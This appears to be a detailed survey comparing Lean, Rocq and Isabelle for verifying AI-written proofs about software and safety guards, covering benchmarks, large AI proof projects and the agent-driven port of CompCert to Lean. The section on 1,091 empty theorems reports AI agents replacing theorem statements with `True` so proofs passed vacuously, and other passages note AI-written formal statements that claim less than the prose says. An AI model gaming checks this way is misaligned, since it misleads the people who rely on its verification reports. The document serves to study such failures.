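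Isabelle relies on its programming language, ML, to prevent false theorems, so the ML compiler and runtime are part of the trusted base. This matters more than it does for Lean, because another program can recheck Lean proofs. Isabelle theories can also contain their own ML code and use oracles, which are procedures that declare something a theorem without proving it. Isabelle tracks oracles, including `sorry`, so an auditor can check which ones a theorem depends on.

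A sceptic who wants further assurance can have Isabelle record and export proof terms. In 2021, Simon Roßkopf and Tobias Nipkow formalized Isabelle's underlying logic and verified a checker for these terms, which they ran on a range of theories. They describe the checker as inefficient. Isabelle thus has the parts for a proof-checking system like Lean's, but nobody has turned them into a command that an ordinary user could run on a million-line proof.

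| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck in a separate process | `lake check`, Comparator | `rocqchk` | Possible with exported proof terms |
| Second checker with its own code | nanoda and others | MetaRocq's, for most of the language | Roßkopf and Nipkow's, but slow |
| What has a proof | con-leche is consistent if set theory is | MetaRocq's checker follows the rules | The checker follows the rules |
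| Command that shows what a theorem assumes | `#print axioms` | `Print Assumptions` | `thm_oracles`, for oracles only |

A team already working in Isabelle or Rocq need not switch because of this table if it trusts the people who write its proofs. If it plans to reward a model for accepted proofs, or to accept large proofs from outside, staying would mean building much of what Lean now provides.

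### Buzzard's questions

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. He had in mind the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October, 290 of which came with Lean code.

Lean can accept a proof whose formal statement doesn't match the claim it is meant to prove. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorem in these cases,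 but a hasty reader could assume it did because the code was published alongside the papers.

Checking whether the code compiles can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs such code in a sandbox, since a Lean file from an AI system could in principle delete everything on the computer.

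The remaining two questions are whether the proof uses only the standard axioms and whether a second kernel agrees. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows what all four questions reveal in practice. The website had 26 Lean files behind pages that described theorems as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean, and eight theorems now listed the axiom of choice, contrary to the site's descriptions. In the example given, nobody had edited the proof, but a new Lean release had changed how a routine fact about even numbers was proved. An audit should therefore compare the axioms with a list of acceptable ones rather than treat every change as a problem.

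The site's most serious problem was that thirteen statements in the prose on its pages claimed more than the files proved, which the kernels could not detect. This is a small sample from one website, but it is consistent with OpenAI's 38 papers. People looking for errors in machine-checked work will probably find more by reading the statements than by running a seventh kernel.

The explanation that comes with a proof can also be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof OpenAI wrote in ordinary language. Such a mismatch doesn't affect the Lean theorem, but it means that a successful Lean check doesn't verify the written argument. A safety team could have the same problem with a model that proves a guard correct and then explains why in English, since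 the explanation might describe a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program halts. People still resolve individual cases by reading both versions and asking the author.

A theorem's statement gets harder to check by reading as the number of definitions it depends on grows. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who says they have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The classification lists every finite simple group, so if one of the exceptional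 groups were defined incorrectly, the theorem would most likely be false and have no proof.

Safety theorems don't usually have this advantage. A mistake in the definition of a guard, an honest overseer or a harmful action often makes the theorem easier to prove, as with the guard that refuses everything. In that case a finished proof is no evidence that the definitions are right. DeMillo and Lipton have argued since their 1979 paper with Alan Perlis that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and using it. This is a good description of how a team should treat its definitions, but it is an unconvincing objection to checking a long proof by machine, since tired readers miss errors that a kernel catches.

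Some of that criticism can itself take the form of theorems. For the spending guard, a second theorem could say that it approves any purchase the agent can afford:

```
theorem approves_affordable (limit spent cost : Nat)
    (h : spent + cost ≤ limit) :
    step limit spent cost = spent + cost := by
  simp [step, h]
```

The guard that refuses everything fails this test. A reviewer can ask for more theorems of the same kind, such as one stating that the guard leaves the total unchanged when it refuses. But no theorem about this model will show that it leaves out refunds, so someone who knows how the payments work has to notice the omission.

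## How well do AI models write proofs in each system?

The best AI models can now write very long proofs in both Lean and Rocq. Their most famous results in mathematics are in Lean, while their largest software project is in Rocq. The evidence on Isabelle is older and comes mostly from models trained specially for it. Few experiments give one model the same task in several systems, so Lean's lead in published results may only reflect that people train and test models on it more, not that models are better at it.

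### Why most AI provers use Lean

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof are in Lean, as is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released in November. Specialized provers also use Lean, including Harmonic's Aristotle and Goedel-Prover, which anyone can download. Xu and colleagues reviewed 58 recent papers on AI proving and found only eight that used Isabelle.

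Lean got ahead of Isabelle despite having fewer human-written proofs for models to learn from. By Xu and colleagues' count, Isabelle's standard library and the AFP had 5.4 million lines, against about 1.2 million for Mathlib. Researchers who had moved from Isabelle to Lean gave them two main reasons: models have trouble writing Isar, and Isabelle had no good way for machine-learning software to send commands and read replies across many copies running at once. The second problem matters because a lab that trains a model on accepted proofs has to check an enormous number of attempts. Once it can check them efficiently, the model generates its own training data, and the size of the human-written library matters less.

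Competition mathematics also helped Lean. Of 46 papers on AI proving since 2024 that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 30 dealt only with competition problems, which are easy to state using Mathlib and easy to score. Lean's lead then led to more work in Lean. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Lean to test models on software proofs because most recent provers were built for Lean.

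DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes Prove2Me, the Lean platform on which Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem. It keeps a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, so that many agents can work on different branches. For the spending guard, `never_over` would be at the top of the tree. One agent could prove that a single step stays within the limit while another assumed that result and did the induction. The Fermat proof had 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), so tracking their dependencies was a large job. Someone could build a similar platform for Rocq or Isabelle, since both can check a theorem while assuming its lemmas.

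AI-assisted Lean projects have grown very quickly. Voss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* that the Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis would fill 250,000 pages. OpenAI took 17 hours to check its 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in Lean. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours, assuming a week of work for each page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times as much for a page of research. Both assumptions are guesses, and the 17 hours may include many agents working at once, but the time saved must still be huge.

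### Why scores in mathematics may not carry over to software

A model that proves a theorem about real numbers uses definitions that appeared many times in its training data. In a software project, the important definitions are usually new to the model. No library has lemmas about this particular `step` and `run`, and in a real guard those functions would depend on other local definitions of accounts, permissions and logs.

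VeriSoftBench tests this situation with 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on compilers, programming languages, cryptographic circuits and similar subjects. A typical task is to prove that a project's two definitions of how programs run agree, for a programming language also defined in that project. Xin and colleagues left out theorems that a standard tactic such as `grind` could prove alone.

Each model took two versions of the test. The easier version provided only the definitions and lemmas that the human proof needed. The harder one provided the whole repository, or as much of it as fit in the model's context window. The general-purpose models had eight attempts at each theorem and up to three rounds of repairs using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover also had eight attempts, but without the repair rounds.

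| Model | Needed material only | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Even when given the right lemmas, the best model failed on 59% of the theorems, so finding the relevant material was only part of the problem. Long chains of definitions were a bigger problem. Given only the material it needed, Gemini proved 38% of theorems with chains of up to three links, but only 21% of those with chains of seven or more. Theorems in the benchmark relied on an average of about 38 items from elsewhere in their project, including the definitions behind other definitions. Problems from PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, rely on none.

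Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transfer poorly to software, but their evidence is limited because it comes mainly from Goedel-Prover, a fairly small model. Aristotle, also a specialized prover, solved 69 of 100 tasks, while Gemini solved 65 of the same 100. Each task included the lemmas that preceded the theorem in its file. When Xin and colleagues removed these lemmas, Gemini's score dropped to 41%. A team can therefore help a model a great deal by first breaking a theorem into sensible lemmas, much as Isabelle users do for Sledgehammer.

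The Beneficial AI Foundation helped produce another test, the vericoding benchmark, in 2025. The model is given a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Dafny sends its proof obligations to an automatic solver, so the user often has to supply only a few hints, whereas a Lean user has to write the proof. The three languages also had different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and the benchmark doesn't cover Rocq or Isabelle.

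### What newer models do with software in Lean

VeriSoftBench tested models from 2025 and allowed them only a few rounds of repairs. An agent in late 2026 can search the repository, run Lean as often as needed and write its own lemmas.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize part of the C program that runs most Python code. An agent translates a function into Lean line by line, tests the translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proves theorems about it. A second agent reviews the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review. The project had 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and covered about 16% of the program.

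One of those functions counts the numbers in a Python range. The C code uses unsigned arithmetic that wraps around, as the C version of the spending guard did, so the Lean copy must too. If the agent had used ordinary integers, it could have proved a theorem that was false for the real program. Testing makes such mistakes less likely but can't rule them out, since nobody has proved that the copies match the C code.

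The work led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Verification also helped Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, find bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Trying to prove that code is correct evidently finds problems that a strong model otherwise misses.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss another case in *The proof is in the spec*. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic had Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus call this a very good way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the right specification and model of the code. Their company sells help with this, so they have a stake in the claim, but the CPython project supports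 it because much of that project's procedure checks that the Lean copy is faithful.

A common way to verify a program is to have a tool read the code and its specification and generate the statements that need proof. Lean's developers (2026) said in a June talk that this approach hasn't scaled in proof assistants so far. Adam Chlipala's group at MIT documented this old problem in Rocq, and Lean's developers say Lean has it too.

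### From one compiler pass to a CPU interpreter in Rocq

Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of a pass in CertiCoq, the compiler for Rocq programs. The pass gives every intermediate result a name. In the spending guard, it would turn the test `spent + cost <= limit` into two steps, first computing `total = spent + cost` and then comparing `total` with the limit. The idea is simple, but the proof has to handle the scope of each new name and functions returned by other functions.

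Human experts had already spent several months verifying a related pass, which rewrites each function to take the rest of the computation as an extra argument. Paraskevopoulou gave Claude that proof as a template. Claude's proof took about 96 hours, judging by the dates of its first and last saved versions. It has about 6,000 lines and the human proof has 4,200, though the paper's abstract gives larger counts of 7,800 and 5,300. Claude's proof is nearly 50% longer by either count.

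The comparison of days with months overstates the AI's advantage, because the human experts had to invent the method that Claude adapted. People also chose the overall approach, reviewed the proofs and explained some of the reasoning in English, although they wrote no Rocq proofs themselves. However, a researcher on the project had once tried to write the same proof by hand and gave up because it was too complex and took too long.

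The human proof also covers programs that run forever. Claude proved with a counterexample that the technique used for those programs fails for the new pass, so its main theorem covers only programs that finish. This gap matters for safety work because a monitor is usually meant to keep running.

Another Rocq project had no human help after the initial requirements. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. Within 30 minutes, the agent wrote its own specifications and 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which it extracted 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter then ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million semi-random inputs without crashing.

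The specifications mattered as much as the proofs. For an instruction that jumps to a computed address and saves the return address, the agent specified the two new values and also that memory and every other register stay the same. Without that second part, an interpreter that jumped correctly but corrupted an unrelated register would have passed. Because the agent chose these properties itself, it could have misread the instruction manual and put the same mistake in both the program and its specification.

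Fang and Xiong gave the same model the same task and 30-minute limit in Dafny, and it failed to complete the verification. They think it failed because Dafny gives less useful feedback than Rocq. The agent learns little when Dafny's solver runs out of time, whereas Rocq displays the remaining goal when a proof fails. For instance, if the agent had forgotten to assume that the spending guard starts within its limit, Rocq would display that inequality as the goal left to prove.

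This result is opposite to the vericoding scores, where Dafny did far better than Lean. A plausible explanation is that solvers help most when the model is weak or the programs are small, while visible goals help an agent that can work through a long series of repairs. But the result comes from only one pair of runs on one task. Lean and Isabelle also display their goals, so they probably share any advantage Rocq had over Dafny.

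More recent work has made the earlier Rocq benchmarks outdated. In 2024, Cobblestone proved fewer than half of the theorems in its tests, even with CoqHammer's help. Such scores are still useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to what a current agent can do in a week.

### Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In the largest Rocq result, from October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

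Claude has proved that the programs at 239 fuzz-test entry points exit normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them on many widely used libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Fuzz tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because the number of different files under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

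Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines of Rocq. The two figures may measure different things. Even 180 million lines is more than three times the length of the largest Lean repository that de Moura listed that month. Anthropic says the project took a few weeks.

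The team probably chose Rocq because of experience with it. Jason Gross, one of the researchers, helped write Fiat Cryptography in Rocq, and another, Nickolai Zeldovich, had used it to verify file systems. Researchers at MIT had also built a formal model of RISC-V in Rocq, and the October theorems are about RISC-V programs. But if Claude had been much worse at Rocq than at Lean, the team would have had a strong reason to switch.

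The theorems are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the C compiler being correct, but they do depend on a model of the processor and Linux. In that model, each program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. The model doesn't cover servers that handle many requests at once, or any part of a library that the entry points don't reach.

Few servers use RISC-V processors, so a team that runs one of these libraries will usually run different machine code from the code in the theorem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that two security firms used frontier models and human experts to verify a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and many servers. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, and the firms have so far published one such program.

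A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. The C version of the spending guard, which approved a purchase of almost $43 million, would pass this kind of fuzz test because the wraparound doesn't cause an error. Showing that a guard works requires a specification of what it should do, which fuzz tests don't provide.

The count of 239 entry points is also not a success rate. Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and specifications for some targets that Claude couldn't prove. In other cases, Claude found and patched a bug. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

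### How much the proof language matters in Isabelle

Isabelle has the best-controlled evidence that a model's score depends on the proof language as well as on the model and the mathematics. Xu and colleagues trained two versions of each of two language models, one to write Isar and one to write MiniLang, their simpler proof language for Isabelle. They tested both versions on PISA, a benchmark of goals from the AFP.

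The main change is that MiniLang makes references explicit. Suppose a proof about the spending guard has established that `spent + cost ≤ 100`, in a fact labelled `ok`, and needs to conclude that two purchases of the same size would cost at most 200. In Isar, the next two steps might look like this, with `ATP` standing for a call to an automatic prover:

```
hence "cost ≤ 100" by ATP
hence "2 * cost ≤ 200" by ATP
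```

Here `hence` passes along whatever the proof established just before. In MiniLang, each fact has a name, and each step lists the facts it uses:

```
HAVE single: "cost ≤ 100" END WITH ok
HAVE double: "2 * cost ≤ 200" END WITH single
```

A person may find the first version more natural, but if a model inserts a line between the two Isar steps, `hence` will refer to the new line and the proof may break. MiniLang also has only 16 commands, compared with more than 29 in Isar, and fewer ways to write the same thing.

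With MiniLang, the models' first-attempt success rate was up to 29% higher than with Isar, even though they had about 15% fewer proofs to learn from. They made fewer mistakes in both reasoning and syntax. They proved a larger share of theorems in one attempt than the 65.7% that Baldur, an earlier system, proved in 64 attempts. Some of the gain may come from MiniLang's improved version of Sledgehammer rather than from its notation.

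This still matters when choosing a proof assistant. If changing the surface language and automation makes this much difference within one logic, a gap between Lean and Isabelle scores would be weak evidence about whether dependent types are easier for models than higher-order logic. Isabelle's developers could also fix such a gap.

PISA scores aren't comparable with VeriSoftBench scores because PISA is a random sample that includes many easy steps, while Xin and colleagues removed the easy theorems from VeriSoftBench.

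There is less evidence about the newest models. The giant AI-written proofs that made news in 2026 were in Lean or Rocq. Current models can write Isabelle proofs, which Paulson has been tidying up with Sledgehammer, but his remarks are a user's impressions and don't include a success rate.

### Comparisons with the same model and the same task

| Comparison | Same model? | Same task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
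| MiniLang and Isar, both in Isabelle | Yes | Yes | MiniLang up to 29% better |
| Rocq and Dafny, CPU interpreter | Yes | Yes | Only Rocq finished in 30 minutes |
| Aristotle and Gemini, both in Lean | No | Yes | 69% and 65% |
| Lean, Verus and Dafny, vericoding | Yes | No | 27%, 44% and 82% |
| Claude and human experts, CertiCoq | No | No | Days and months |

None of these compares Lean with Rocq or Isabelle. The ITPEval benchmark comes closer, as does a pair of matched runs in which agents optimized CompCert in Lean and in Rocq.

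Lean's advantage most likely comes mainly from training, tools and attention. A general-purpose model wrote the Rocq proofs about 123 libraries within weeks of the Fermat proof, which it probably couldn't have done if it were seriously weak in Rocq. A model may still need more attempts, and therefore more money, in one system than in another, but line counts such as 13 million or 180 million don't measure that difference.

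Some people who could use either Lean or Rocq now pick Lean. A researcher at zkSecurity, a cryptography firm, has Claude Code write programs directly in RISC-V assembly and prove them correct in Lean. The idea comes from a 2013 paper that used Rocq. The researcher had wanted to try it for about ten years but was put off by how much work it took to write the proofs by hand.

The difference between the systems is probably larger for a team that can't send its code to an outside company. Such a team needs a model it can run on its own machines, and the specialized provers it could download mostly write Lean. Those provers would help with a theorem about probability. Goedel-Prover's 5% on VeriSoftBench suggests they would help much less with a guard, so a general-purpose open model might be the better choice there.

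## Can work be moved from one system to another?

Work can be moved between the systems, and with AI agents this takes much less effort than it used to. In August and September 2026, one expert directing AI agents moved most of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The older, mechanical way of translating proofs is more exact, but it doesn't yet work for large Lean libraries, and its output is awkward to build on. The hard part of an AI port is checking whether the new theorems mean the same as the old ones.

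### Why a proof can't simply be copied

The spending guard looks much the same in all three systems, and anyone who knows two of them could port it in minutes. Larger projects are harder to port because the systems have different foundations.

The systems use different logics. Rocq has dependent types, but HOL Light, a close relative of Isabelle/HOL, doesn't, so its library describes vectors of length *n* using a type with *n* elements in place of the number *n*. The systems also construct the same objects differently. HOL Light represents a real number by functions *f* on the natural numbers for which *f*(*n*)/*n* approaches it, while Rocq's standard library uses another construction. Mathematicians regard the two types as the same numbers, but Rocq can't apply a theorem about one to the other.

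Libraries also use different conventions. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 in HOL Light, which uses ordinary Euclidean length, and length 4 in Rocq's MathComp-Analysis, which uses the largest coordinate. A proof that ends in Lean's `grind` or Isabelle's `metis` relies on a tool that the other system doesn't have, so that step needs a new proof. *Mixing HOL and Coq in Dedukti (Extended Abstract)* (Assaf, 2015) notes that there is also no standard way to export proofs from a system.

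### Exact translation through Dedukti

Mechanical translators convert the individual logical steps of a proof rather than its text. Translating directly among ten systems would take 90 programs, one for each direction of each pair. With a shared intermediate format, 20 are enough.

Dedukti is such a format, a small language in which the user declares the rules of a logic and then writes proofs that follow them. The user can also declare rewrite rules, such as one that turns (*x* + 1) + *y* into (*x* + *y*) + 1. Dedukti then treats the two expressions as identical and needs no proof that they are equal. Lean and Rocq handle such calculations the same way. *Dedukti* (2023) describes translations from HOL Light and from Matita, a system similar to Rocq. It also suggests using Dedukti as an independent checker for other systems' proofs.

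In *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, Blanqui and Gontard (2026) used Dedukti to move HOL Light's main analysis library into Rocq. HOL Light took two and a half hours to check and record the proofs. The translated files came to 91 gigabytes, and Rocq needed 21 hours to check them. The files are so large because HOL Light's logic works in tiny steps, and even renaming a variable counts as one.

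The raw output is also hard to use. Here is part of what Rocq receives for the natural numbers:

```
Axiom num : Type'.
Axiom mk_num : ind -> num.
Axiom dest_num : num -> ind.
```

This `num` is a new type unrelated to Rocq's own `nat`, so someone whose guard uses `nat` can't apply a translated theorem about `num`. Blanqui and Gontard fix this by alignment. They prove in Rocq that `nat` has all the properties by which HOL Light defines `num`, then replace `num` with `nat` everywhere. This is safe because the later HOL Light proofs rely only on those properties. For the real numbers, they use a classical theorem that any two complete ordered fields have the same structure.

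The alignments take about 8,000 lines, although new tactics automate many of them. The alignments give Rocq users more than 20,000 theorems. Rocq already had many of these, but some are new, such as the ratio test, which says that a series converges if each term is at most some fixed fraction of the size of the one before. Aligning that theorem took about 500 lines. Its statement still gives the dimension as a type, in HOL Light's style, and Rocq's search commands may not find it until someone unfolds some definitions.

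The published package contains only definitions and statements, because the proofs are too big to distribute. Users can regenerate the proofs with a script, but now that the files depend on Rocq's MathComp library, checking them takes several days.

Translating from HOL Light to Rocq is easier than the reverse because HOL Light has the simpler logic. Translating from Rocq to HOL Light would require eliminating dependent types, which nobody knows how to do in general. Isabelle is harder to translate from than HOL Light because it has extra features such as type classes, and a translator for it is still in progress. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) presents the first translation of a large part of Lean's logic. The translation works on small libraries but not yet on anything the size of Mathlib. Even when it does, someone will have to prove a new set of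 alignments for each destination. For now, a safety team that wants to move work between Lean, Rocq and Isabelle will have to use AI or do it by hand.

### ITPEval's one-attempt test

A language model can skip the low-level steps and write a new file in the target system's own style. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, July 2026) measured how well this works, using 6,848 theorems and lemmas in Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Five models translated files in all 12 directions between the four systems. In one task they translated only the statements, and in the other they translated the proofs as well. Each model had one attempt per file and couldn't run the proof assistant. A translation counted as a success only if the target system accepted the whole file.

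GPT-5.5 did best overall:

| Source of the files | Statements | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained files | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| Real libraries | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Competition problems | 30.7% | Not tested |
| All | 29.1% | 10.5% |

The self-contained files bring their own definitions and axioms. Most come from an earlier Lean and Rocq benchmark in *Babel-formal*, where Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau tried using proof terms to translate between the two systems. The library files prove well-known theorems in each community's preferred style, with its own lemma names and tactics. Because success fell so sharply on these files, Wu and colleagues conclude that libraries are the main obstacle. Differences in logic mattered much less, since translating between systems with similar logics was hardly easier than translating between systems with different logics.

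GPT-5.5's overall success rate of 29.1% is too optimistic for anyone choosing among Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, because it includes translations into HOL Light. GPT-5.5 translated 81% of statements into HOL Light correctly, which accounts for 946 of its 1,360 successes. Its success rate across the other three targets was about 12%.

Some of the accepted statements were also wrong. For competition problems translated into Lean, Wu and colleagues had Lean try to prove that each accepted statement and a reference version imply each other. Both proofs succeeded for 174 of 322 statements, or 54%. The other 46% aren't all mistakes, since the proof search was deliberately simple. One supposed mistake uses natural-number subtraction, which stops at zero, where the reference uses integer subtraction. The two versions are equivalent because the equation sets the difference to 14,238, and natural-number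 subtraction can only give that answer when integer subtraction does too.

Wu and colleagues also timed the checkers on 16 files. When restarted for each file, Isabelle took 472.2 seconds in total and HOL Light took 527.4. Keeping a session open and clearing it between files cut this to 6.9 seconds for Isabelle and 149.0 for HOL Light. With similar measures, Lean took 3.7 seconds and Rocq took 0.5. Isabelle's slow start is therefore not a good reason to avoid it for AI work, provided that someone sets up the server to reuse a session in this way.

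### How agents moved CompCert to Lean

*CompCert4Lean* describes a far larger translation, covering CompCert from typed C to x86-64 assembly. AI agents turned 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean, counting comments and blank lines. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol until mid-September and on GPT-6 Astra after that.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the scope | 11–17 August | 0.3 |
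| Try out risky design choices | 11–16 August | 8.8 |
| Translate definitions and statements | 17–20 August | 2.2 |
| Review and repair them | 20 August–2 September | 49.0 |
| Rebuild the proofs | 2–21 September | 22.1 |
| Finish the remaining proofs with human guidance | 21–22 September | 0.7 |
| Assemble and test the compiler | 22–24 September | 0.4 |

The order of the stages matters because hundreds of proofs can depend on one definition. If an agent gets the definition of memory slightly wrong, every agent that builds on it inherits the mistake. The expert therefore had the agents translate all the definitions and theorem statements first, in 166 units, and leave most of the proofs for later.

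Infinite traces were one of the risky choices. A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs a program produces, and it never ends for a program such as a monitor that is meant to run forever. Rocq can define an endless list directly as a coinductive type. The version of Lean that the agents used allows coinductive definitions of propositions but not of data. They represented an endless trace as a function from positions to events:

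```
abbrev TraceInf (Event : Type) := Nat → Event
```

Position 0 holds the first event, so dropping that event moves every later event down one position. CompCert also builds endless traces out of finite chunks. To look up the tenth event, the Lean version counts through the chunks. Every chunk has to contain at least one event, or the count might never reach ten.

The new representation changes what "equal" means. In Lean, two traces with the same event at each position are equal. Rocq doesn't automatically treat two endless lists as equal when all their events match, so CompCert has a separate relation for that. The agents kept the relation and proved that it agrees with position-by-position equality. Before anyone relied on the new traces, the agents also used them to rebuild one of CompCert's arguments about endless programs.

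### The 1,091 theorems that said nothing

The first review found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements or generated facts with `True`. For the spending guard, the equivalent would be:

```
theorem never_over (limit spent : Nat) (costs : List Nat)
    (h : spent ≤ limit) : True := by
  trivial
```

The name and the hypothesis are right, and the proof is valid, but the theorem isn't about spending. Earlier builds had given no warning. The project's main file didn't import any of the translated modules, so a build that seemed to compile the whole project successfully had compiled almost nothing.

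Agents then compared the definitions and statements with the Rocq source in 11 broad rounds of review. At the worst point, 104 units had at least one critical finding. This stage used 59% of the recorded tokens, more than twice as many as rebuilding the proofs. *CompCert4Lean* suggests that fewer rounds might have been enough, since the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third round.

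The agents still had to prove 4,738 of the 4,908 statements on the project's list. Working in parallel with little human involvement, they proved about 90% of these, and the expert then guided separate sessions on the other 471. The proofs exposed a few mistakes that every review had missed. Four theorems about floating-point conversion were false because the translated code could convert 1.0 to 0. An agent can waste days on a false theorem, so the workflow let agents reopen a definition if they could prove it was wrong.

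The expert sent 1,071 substantive messages, of which 951 were about organizing the work. Only three proposed a technical approach, and one of those was a mistake. The expert suggested replacing the empty statements with `sorry`, and an agent replied that they needed to restore the original statements and leave only the proofs missing. Still, it took an expert to decide what to review and when to stop, and the number of messages is a poor measure of the hours that took.

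### Is it still the same theorem?

Lean has checked all 4,908 proofs, and they use only its three standard axioms. But there is no machine-checked proof that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones. The evidence that they match consists of the reviews and many tests.

In the best test, both compilers produced exactly the same intermediate code after each of nine stages for 18,807 C programs compiled with optimization. This test caught every kind of mistake the researchers deliberately introduced into the Lean version. The researchers also ran 202 functions from the formal specification on 37.4 million inputs, with identical results.

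These tests check the compiler much better than they check the theorem. CompCert's theorem doesn't apply to C programs that go wrong. If the Lean definition of C put too many programs in that category, the compiler would still pass all the tests, but its theorem would apply to fewer programs. Only the reviews could catch this, and the expert decided to go ahead even though 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result in the last round.

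A translation can in principle be proved equivalent to the original. The company Theorem has built a tool that reads Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook and proved the translations correct without help. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) puts the full translation at about 60,000 lines of Lean and the proof of equivalence at about 720,000 lines of Rocq. Gross calls the Lean code non-idiomatic, so it may have some of the drawbacks of Dedukti's output.

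At the same ratio of 12 to 1, the CompCert port would need almost five million lines of equivalence proof. That would have been unrealistic in 2024, but in October 2026 Claude's proofs about open-source libraries came to at least 180 million lines, so length is no longer the obstacle. However, nobody has shown that the method works on a compiler like CompCert, which is much more complex than a textbook.

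### Optimizing the compiler in Lean and in Rocq

After the port, GPT-6 Astra had 24 hours of active work on each version to make compiled programs run faster without breaking the correctness theorem. On 29 small programs, its best Lean version cut running time by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and its best Rocq version cut it by 2.3%. On ten inputs from a standard set of larger benchmarks, the figures were 6.9% and 2.2%. Astra added three new optimizations in Lean and proved them correct, while in Rocq it only adjusted existing ones.

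With only one run per system, this is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. An agent that happens to try a good idea early can spend the rest of the day improving it, so two runs in the same system might also have differed a lot. The code differed in more than its language, since the Lean code was new and came from a workflow designed for agents, while the Rocq code had grown over two decades. Astra completed full builds of 106 variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq, and that difference could be due to the proof language, the build tools or the layout of the code.

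The Lean run also had a head start, because its starting version was already 1.8% faster than the original CompCert across all the programs and inputs. Measured from that version, the improvement was about 9%, still well above Rocq's. Part of that gain came in exchange for longer compile times, which rose by about 19% during the Lean run and 5% during the Rocq run. The finished Lean compiler takes about twice as long to compile a program as the original.

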